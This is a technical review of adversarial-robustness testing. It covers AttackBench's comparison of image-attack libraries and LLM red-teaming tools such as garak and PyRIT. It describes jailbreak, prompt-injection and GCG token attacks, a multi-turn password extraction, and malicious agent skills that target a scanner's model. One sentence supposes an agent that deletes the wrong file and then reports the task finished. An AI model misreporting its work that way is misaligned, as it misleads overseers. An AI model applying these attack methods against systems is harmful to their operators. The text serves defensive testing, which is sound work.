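Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on a large scale in *AttackBench*. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust, along with the inventors' original code where available. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and some of the better ones on four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments, but their counts for each norm add up to 650.

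One of the CIFAR-10 models has no defence. The others use a certified defence, two forms of adversarial training, and a defence that obscures the gradient. On ImageNet, one model has no defence and three use adversarial training.

AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradients) separately. An attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. To enforce the limit without editing the attacks, AttackBench attaches counters to the model. Once an image reaches the limit, the counters return a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but gets no new information from the model.

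AttackBench also saves the best adversarial image found during an attack. This hides a bug in four libraries, whose PGD loops returned the last image even when an earlier one had worked. Users of those libraries could have had worse results than those in the benchmark.

Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings, with two main exceptions. They shortened most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose usual 10,000 steps would exceed the limit of 2,000 passes. They also ran attacks that need a fixed epsilon, such as PGD, inside a search for the smallest epsilon that works. The search doubles epsilon after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that works, then narrows the range between them. Its ten rounds share the 2,000 passes.

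### The optimality score

A success rate at one epsilon says little about other epsilons, so AttackBench scores the whole curve of robust accuracy against epsilon. It first takes, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. These changes together make up the best known attack. An attack's optimality on one model is

`optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A_best)`

where ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known attack fools the model on every image. *A* is the area under the attack's own curve from 0 to ε₀, and *A_best* is the same area for the best known attack. A score of 100% means that the attack found the smallest known change for every image, and 0% means that it fooled the model on none of them within ε₀. The overall score is the average over the models.

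In the following example, the model classifies all four images correctly, so ρ is 1. The table gives the smallest successful change for each image, in units of 1/255.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Here ε₀ is 6. The area under each curve equals the average change, counting anything above 6 as 6. This is 3.5 for attack A, 3.75 for attack B and 3 for the best known attack. Attack A therefore scores (6 − 3.5)/(6 − 3), or 83%, and attack B scores 75%. But at a budget of 2, attack B fools the model on two images and attack A on one. The score suits someone who wants good results across all budgets, but a tester with a fixed budget may need the lower-ranked attack.

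### Where the libraries agree

The libraries give the same result for the simplest attack, the max-norm fast gradient sign method, which has almost no settings that could differ. The versions in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust have identical scores on each of the five CIFAR-10 models, for example 56.2% on the undefended one. The score is low because of the attack rather than the code, since a single step rarely finds the smallest change that fools the model.

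PGD has more settings, and its scores vary more. The table shows the max-norm scores on CIFAR-10.

| Library | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Obscured gradient | Training with augmented data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Torchattacks | 88.6% | 94.5% | 85.1% | 80.9% | 97.8% | 89.4% |
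| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 94.7% | 85.4% | 81.7% | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| ART | 77.4% | 95.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 88.2% |

The averages are within five points of each other. ART has the lowest score on the undefended model and the highest on two of the defended ones, so no library's PGD is simply broken. Different default step sizes would produce this pattern, since a step that suits one model may be too large or too small for another.

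The best attacks for each norm on CIFAR-10 scored between 92.9% and 98.4%. None reached 100%, so a careful tester still has to run several attacks. Most of the top implementations came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original code, while those from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust rarely ranked near the top. Foolbox also supplied many of the worst, mainly weak or fast attacks such as DeepFool.

### The largest gaps

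The most striking result was for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, the original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to random restarts. ART runs five by default and the original code runs one, so each round of ART's search for epsilon can take five times as many passes. If a round normally takes 200 passes, five restarts take 1,000, and the attack can try only two epsilons instead of ten.

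Cinà and colleagues' figures for the other norms suggest that this isn't the only problem. If it were, ART's defaults would be harmless for most users, because without a limit on passes, extra restarts can only make an attack stronger.

| Norm | Original, average | ART, average | Original, undefended model | ART, undefended model | ART's backward passes, undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
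| ℓ1 | 90.9% | 25.6% | 96% | 12% | 457 |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 297 |
| Max norm | 97.5% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 93.2% | 623 |

On the undefended model, ART's APGD scored 12% under ℓ1. Too few gradient computations can't easily explain this score, because ART's APGD used even fewer under ℓ2 and nearly matched the original there. ART's one-step attack scored 26% on the same model, and an iterative attack should not do worse than a single step. ART probably handles the ℓ1 norm incorrectly. The two rows may also compare different algorithms, because the original's entry is APGD-ℓ1, which the paper lists as a separate attack.

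On ImageNet, the original APGD code did badly itself. It scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under the max norm, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used cross-entropy as its loss, while AdvLib defaults to the difference of logits ratio:

`DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)`

Here *z_y* is the logit of the correct class. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change this loss, but cross-entropy can fall almost to zero, as it does after defensive distillation. If the first class is correct and the logits change from 4, 2 and 0 to 40, 20 and 0, cross-entropy falls from about 0.14 to about two billionths, while DLR stays at −0.5.

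The loss is a plausible cause, but probably not enough on its own. The original code scored 97.5% under the max norm on CIFAR-10, and its ℓ1 version was among the best on ImageNet. Foolbox's basic iterative method, which also uses cross-entropy by default, scored 98% on ImageNet under the max norm. Running both versions of APGD with the same loss would be a proper test and would require changing one argument, but the paper does not report such a test.

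### Wrong code or unsuitable defaults

Some of the differences are clearly bugs. Cinà and colleagues mention five programming errors and describe three crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch has an adversarial starting point.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool looks past the end of a list if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN, a minimum-change attack, does the same when it projects the perturbation.

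A bug that gives wrong results without crashing is more dangerous than a crash, because the user may not notice it. Torchattacks' version of FAB, the minimum-change attack in AutoAttack, is an example. Under ℓ1, the original version succeeded on 94% of images for the undefended CIFAR-10 model, and Torchattacks' version on 5%, which is about the share that the model misclassifies without any attack. Both used an average of 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes, so the budget does not explain the gap. Their scores on this model were identical under ℓ2 and the max norm, so the fault must be in the ℓ1 code or its settings. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Harry24k/adversarial-attacks-pytorch issues and pull requests* lists a bug report about ℓ1 FAB in Torchattacks, another about the random start in its ℓ2 PGD, and a pull request that deals with FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

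Other failures probably come from default settings. On the undefended model, Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack used 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently never found a starting point for following the decision boundary. A user could supply starting images from another attack.

Torchattacks' APGD is harder to classify. With CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, it made a single forward pass, computed no gradients and fooled the models on no further images. When Cinà and colleagues reran the leading max-norm attacks one image at a time, the same code scored 98.5%, matching the original implementation. The cause could be a bug in how Torchattacks handles batches or a clash with AttackBench's counters. The main tables alone make the attack look useless.

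Those tables also show a problem with the optimality score. Torchattacks' APGD never fooled a model on an image the model had classified correctly, so by the formula its optimality should be zero, but the published figures range from 56% to 71%. On the model with an obscured gradient, APGD ranks far above the original FAB code, which succeeded on more than 90% of images but needed large changes. Middling scores are therefore hard to interpret without the success rate. With no limit on epsilon, an attack should succeed on every image, so a rate well below 100% is a sign that something went wrong.

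This problem does not affect the comparison of ℓ1 APGD, because ART's version succeeded on 98.8% of images, though with much larger changes than necessary. A tester who used it with a fixed limit on the size of changes would count many of those images as correctly classified and report a robust accuracy that is too high.

The results do not support simply dividing the gaps between libraries into those caused by faulty code and those caused by an unlucky choice of budget. Cinà and colleagues based their explanations on reading the code. These remain hypotheses, because they did not test whether changing the restarts or the loss would close the gaps.

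### ART's Carlini–Wagner attack

Some differences between implementations are deliberate. The original Carlini–Wagner attack uses Adam, which takes one step per gradient, to minimise an objective that combines the size of the change to the input with how far the model is from the wrong answer. Nicolae and colleagues document that ART uses a line search instead. It computes a direction, tries several step sizes along it, and keeps the best.

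For example, suppose the attack is minimising *x*² and is at *x* = 1, where the gradient is 2. A step size of 0.1 moves it to *x* = 0.8. Doubling the step size to 0.2 and then 0.4 would move it to 0.6 and 0.2 instead. A step size of 0.8 overshoots to −0.6, where the objective is higher, so the line search keeps the step size of 0.4. It has made good progress from one gradient, but it needed four evaluations of the objective.

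The change also alters what the learning rate does. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) used Foolbox's version of the attack, with Adam, and found that the learning rate affected its success more than any other setting. In ART, the learning rate is only the first step size that the line search tries, so a value copied from such a paper does not have the same effect.

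In AttackBench, ART's ℓ2 version scored 68.8% on the CIFAR-10 model trained with augmented data, compared with 94.4% for Foolbox's and 95.5% for CleverHans'. ART's version found an adversarial example for only 61% of the images. The pass counts suggest that the line search was not the cause. Trying a step size takes a forward pass, but ART's version averaged only 476 forward passes, compared with 1,523 backward ones. CleverHans' version used 1,000 of each.

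Cinà and colleagues found that some versions of the attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, although a single backward pass through the difference would be enough. ART's wrapper makes this more likely because `class_gradient` has no option for the difference between two scores, whereas a Foolbox attack can differentiate that difference directly. ART's DeepFool has the same imbalance, with about five backward passes for every forward pass, while Foolbox's uses nearly equal numbers. This is a drawback of a fixed list of wrapper methods, although a user without a limit on passes would notice only a slower attack.

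Petrov and Hospedales also report that ART's basic iterative method at the time did not clip the image after each step, although the published algorithm does. They used 100 steps of size 1 so that the total change to a pixel could not exceed their budget of 100. With 100 steps of size 2 and no clipping, a pixel could have changed by 200.

They also took two of their three attacks from ART and the third from Foolbox. Part of any difference between the attacks could therefore come from the libraries, and they did not test this by running the same attack from both.

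### Neutrality, upkeep and the missing test

AttackBench can't show whether a framework-neutral library gives the same result on every framework, because all its models run in PyTorch and its counters rely on a PyTorch feature. It therefore tested ART's PyTorch wrapper, Foolbox's PyTorch support and CleverHans' PyTorch folder. It has no results for TensorFlow or JAX, whose users may get different versions of some attacks.

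Within PyTorch, a library's framework neutrality doesn't predict the quality of its implementations. Foolbox and ART are both neutral, but Foolbox had some of the best implementations and ART some of the worst. The PyTorch-only libraries also vary, with AdvLib near the top and DeepRobust lower down. Upkeep doesn't explain the ranking well either, since ART's developers were still publishing new versions after Foolbox's had nearly stopped. The study can't separate the effects of neutrality and upkeep because it covers only six libraries, which differ in many other ways.

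It gives a rough measurement of how much neutrality slows an attack. On the model trained with augmented data, max-norm PGD took 474 seconds in ART and between 449 and 454 seconds in Foolbox, Torchattacks and DeepRobust. Copying to and from NumPy therefore added perhaps 5% to the running time for a fairly large network, though the jobs ran on a shared cluster and the timings are noisy. AdvLib took 282 seconds, probably because it alone accepts a different epsilon for each image in a batch, which makes the search for the smallest epsilon much more efficient.

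Rony and Ben Ayed, who co-wrote AttackBench, also wrote AdvLib, and members of the AttackBench team invented σ-zero, DDN and FMN, three of the top-ranked attacks. The team published its code and chose a metric that applies equally to every attack, so this is no reason to dismiss the ranking. But people who know a library well are less likely to run it with unsuitable settings, which may have contributed to AdvLib's success. The ranking would be more convincing if an outside group repeated the comparison.

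The project's own pages report no such repetition. In August 2025, AttackBench's website still listed 102 implementations and 815 comparisons. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same results without new experiments. It attributes the 90.9% for ℓ1 APGD to AdvLib, but the scores for individual models show that this figure belongs to the original code and that AdvLib's version averaged about 81%. The rankings describe the libraries as they were in 2024 and may not reflect later fixes.

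Neither DEEPSEC nor AttackBench separates differences caused by the framework or wrapper from differences caused by the attack code, and a user who switches frameworks needs to know about both. ART's NumPy version of PGD would make the first kind fairly easy to test. A tester could load the same weights into a PyTorch model and a TensorFlow model, check that their logits agree on clean images, and run the attack on both with one restart and no random start. Any difference would come from the frameworks or the wrappers, since the attack code is the same. Running ART's PyTorch version on the PyTorch model as well would show any difference due to the attack code. The tester should compare the results image by image, because two versions can have the same robust accuracy while failing on different images.

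## Testing language models through their text interface: garak and similar tools

A tester who reaches a language model over a network sends text and gets text back. The provider may run the model in PyTorch, JAX or its own software, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Normalisation, devices and gradients stay on the provider's side, so most of what ART's wrappers and EagerPy do is unnecessary.

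However, language models are harder to score than image classifiers. A classifier's output only has to be compared with the correct class, but a language model can reply in many ways, so a person or a program has to decide whether each reply is a failure.

Scanners automatically send a large set of test prompts to a language model and check the replies. Many of the tests are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its own rules, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

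### How garak works

Leon Derczynski released the first version of garak, one of the best-known open-source scanners, in 2023, and the chip company NVIDIA now maintains it. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that finds the services on a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. A scan uses five kinds of component:

- A generator connects garak to the system under test.
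- A probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure.
- A detector scores each reply for that failure.
- A buff changes prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.
- A harness runs the probes with the matching detectors.

A generator does the same job as an ART wrapper but only has to take a prompt and return text. Any Python function or web service can therefore be a target, even one that doesn't use a language model.

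The version 0.18.0 page for NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists connectors for models that run locally, hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others, and complete applications. The tool has more than 190 probes, which cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, harmful content, false claims and attacks on software that uses the model's output. Some probes test agents or send images and audio.

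### One probe from start to finish

Language models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices such a name can publish malicious code under it and wait for programmers to install it. garak's package hallucination probe tests for this with coding requests. The following command runs the Python version of the probe on a hosted model:

```
python -m garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano \
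    --spec probes.packagehallucination.Python
```

For a model that runs locally in Ollama, only the target changes:

```
python -m garak --target_type ollama --target_name llama3.2 \
    --spec probes.packagehallucination.Python
```

The scan then runs as follows:

1. The probe combines request phrases with coding tasks, such as storing a password safely, to make its prompts.
2. The generator sends each prompt to the model, five times by default, because the replies vary.
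3. The detector finds the packages that the code imports and looks for them in Python's standard library and in a stored list from PyPI, the main Python repository.
4. It gives the reply a score of 1 if a package is missing from both, and 0 otherwise.
5. garak logs every prompt, reply and score, copies the failures to a separate file, and reports the failure rate.

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) used garak to test how often language models write code importing nonexistent packages. They give the plausible-sounding `securehashlib` as an example. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of the ten, Mamba-Codestral, has a different architecture from most language models but could be tested the same way. Failure rates ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%, depending on the model and the programming language.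 The published rates fit 455 replies per model and language, so the lowest represents a single bad reply. Models specialised for coding failed about twice as often as general ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Even this simple detector can be wrong. According to garak's documentation, the Python detector's default package list dates from 31 October 2024, so a model that correctly recommends a package published in 2025 will fail the test. A more dangerous error occurs if an attacker registered an invented name before that date, because the detector then accepts the package as real. The introduction to the same page still gives December 2021 as the default list's date, so testers should check which list their scan used.

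### PyRIT and AI-Infra-Guard

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe Microsoft's PyRIT as "model- and platform-agnostic", which is close to IBM's wording for ART. PyRIT's targets, converters and scorers correspond roughly to garak's generators, buffs and detectors. In PyRIT, an orchestrator combines these into an attack, and a memory component stores each prompt before and after conversion.

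garak mostly runs prepared tests, although it has some adaptive probes. PyRIT's users set an objective and can have a second language model pursue it over several turns, choosing each message in light of the previous reply. In a demonstration on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password, PyRIT extracted the password on the first four of ten levels.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that large-scale testing also helps the team estimate how likely a failure is. If a prompt causes a failure in 1% of replies, five attempts have about a 5% chance of revealing it, and a tester would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance.

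Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard examines the software around a model as well as the model itself. According to Zorz (2026), it identifies server software such as Ollama and vLLM and checks the version against more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities. This check depends entirely on which software runs the model. The tool can also run jailbreak tests and inspect agent skills (add-ons that give an agent new instructions or abilities).

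AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to check whether a skill looks malicious. On 5,520 samples labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 1.20% to 18.67% of the clean skills, depending on the language model. Suppose a company checks 1,000 skills, of which ten are malicious, and the tool catches all ten. It would also flag about 12 clean skills at the lower rate and about 185 at the higher rate, at which 95% of its warnings would be false. A malicious skill can also contain instructions aimed at the scanner's language model. Tencent's developers have added protection against this but do not claim it is unbreakable.

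| | garak | PyRIT | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Broad scans with prepared tests | Custom attacks, often over several turns | Checks of servers, agent skills and models |
| Scoring | Mostly word matching and trained classifiers | Often a language model | Version matching and a language model |
| Main work for the user | Choosing probes and checking the failures | Writing objectives and scoring instructions | Choosing the judging model and reviewing warnings |

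### What text-only access gains and loses

Testing through the text interface lets a team run the same prompts on models from several vendors. The team can also test the finished product, including the filters and tools that a gradient attack on the bare model would miss.

A tester who has only the text interface can't compute gradients, read activations or retrain the model. A clean scan shows only that the prompts it tried failed. PGD on an image classifier at least searches for the worst change within a stated budget (epsilon), but language models have no natural equivalent of that budget because an attacker can usually send almost any text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for attacking language models, therefore compares attacks by number of queries, running time and computation.

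Results also go out of date because providers update hosted models. Derczynski and colleagues warn against treating garak's results as a benchmark, partly because users can configure each scan differently and a reply that is a failure in one product may be acceptable in another.

ART offers little for this kind of testing. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues described it as a library for image systems and said that people testing language models had to rely on code from individual papers. ART's query-only wrapper takes an array and returns classes, so it could suit a language model that sorts messages into spam and non-spam if the user converts the text to numbers, but it does not suit open-ended conversation. ART is more useful for other parts of a product that includes a language model, such as an image classifier or a speech recogniser.

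### Gradients and safety training still need a framework

Open-weight models allow white-box attacks, but the tester has to run the model in a framework. The framework is usually PyTorch, since Hugging Face's Transformers library no longer supports TensorFlow or JAX. AdversariaLLM loads models through Hugging Face and currently supports only open-weight ones because many of its attacks need gradients.

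A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attack can't change a token by a small amount as it would a pixel, so it has to replace the whole token. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to choose promising replacements. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vocabulary entries at one position, replacing token *a* with token *b* changes the loss by about

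`g[b] − g[a]`

This is only an estimate, so GCG runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the best.

GCG chooses tokens directly, but users of a hosted model can only send text. If the attack places "un" next to "able", the tokeniser may merge them into the single token "unable", so the model receives a different input from the one tested. Earlier tools checked only the attacker's part of the text, so they missed merges with the text around it. *AdversariaLLM*'s stricter check caught such errors in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, although they affected only about 2% more of the candidates.

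This check and other corrections to tokenisation raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, although the weights, data and attack algorithm stayed the same. AdversariaLLM's developers also found chat templates that differed from the model developer's own. A chat template is the pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Like faulty normalisation in an image attack, a wrong template can make a model look more robust without triggering an error message.

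A tester can generate a text by attacking an open-weight model, then send the same text to a hosted model. garak and PyRIT both include GCG, so they can use gradients from one model to test another, as in a transfer attack on images.

Defences that change a model's safety training are harder to transfer to other systems. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reimplements seven methods meant to keep a model's safeguards working after someone modifies its weights. The toolkit uses Hugging Face's training code and needs access to the weights, so a company that rents access to a closed model can't apply any of these methods, whatever framework it uses.

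### Filters that fit any model

A company can still put filters around a model it doesn't control. An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Either filter may use a list of forbidden terms or a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text. Because filters work on text, a company can keep the same one if it switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one.

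garak can test a model with and without NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for adding such filters. For open models, NVIDIA also recommends safety training, so that the filter isn't the only protection. As with ART's image filters, a fair test has to include attacks designed to get past the filter. It also needs harmless prompts, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every jailbreak test. AdversariaLLM includes two sets of harmless prompts for this purpose, but it does not yet directly support defences added around a model.

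Text-level tools avoid the framework but depend on other software and services, including the provider's interface. Derczynski and colleagues could not complete one test of Cohere's models because the company's interface rejected the toxic prompts. The study *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models partly because harmful test queries often led to account suspensions. A tester who counts a rejected request as a safe reply measures the provider's filter as well as the model.

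Testing also depends on the model's chat template, which providers apply themselves but anyone running an open-weight model has to apply correctly. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can send the model different text on different days. Agents also depend on protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to find and use outside tools. A filter that reads only the user's message misses instructions in a tool's description or output.

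### How often automatic judges are wrong

Scanners collect too many replies for people to read, so they rely on automatic judges. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) measured the errors of four scanners. They ran about 5,000 prompts on four language models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. The table shows the jailbreak results for GPT-4o.

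| Scanner | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

The same model therefore looked highly vulnerable in two scanners and fairly safe in the other two. Much of the difference must come from the prompts, since each scanner used its own. In garak's worst category, the judge was wrong about 37% of successful attacks. Some of the errors came from crude word matching. One judge took "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model was offering to produce unethical content. Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT's judges, which are language models, the most reliable. They tested 2024 versions of the scanners, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

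Language-model judges can also be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, two of them guard models, against 6,642 human labels. The labelled replies came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. In a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge's accuracy fell to 45% for one combination of model and attack. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

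These results exaggerate how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This selected difficult cases and left out the obvious refusals. It also means the study can't measure how many harmful replies the other judge missed. But people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (22%) harmful, so most of the other judge's warnings in the sample were false.

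False alarms matter most for attacks that try many versions of a prompt and need only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One such attack in the study, Best-of-N, can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it appeared the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

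Judges can also miss real successes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people with red-teaming experience labelled 600 jailbreak attempts on four models. A combination of three automatic evaluators agreed with their labels 89.0% of the time, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the judge. Testers should also label a sample of the replies from their own tests, including some that the judge marked as safe, because checking only flagged replies can't reveal failures the judge missed.

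### Agents and NIST's 2026 draft

Attention is now moving from models' text output to agents' actions. HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* describes the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy as covering mainly predictive and generative AI. The November 2026 draft by Vassilev and colleagues focuses on agents instead. According to NIST, it adds a separate index of attacks on "Agentic SI" systems, using the agency's new term "Super Intelligence" (SI).

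Text-only testing is less complete for agents. An agent might delete the wrong file and then reply that the task is finished, and a detector that reads only the reply would record no failure. The scanner needs a record of the agent's actions and permissions to catch this failure. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues said that garak did not cover code execution or weak access controls in the wider system. The tool has since gained probes for agents, but a harmless reply is still poor evidence that an agent acted safely.

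Agent software also brings back some of the compatibility problems that text-only testing avoided. One product may report each tool call with its arguments, while another returns only the final answer. MCP standardises how agents connect to tools but does not require an agent to show a tester everything it did. A scanner that checks actions may therefore need a separate connector for each agent system, much as ART needs a wrapper for each framework.
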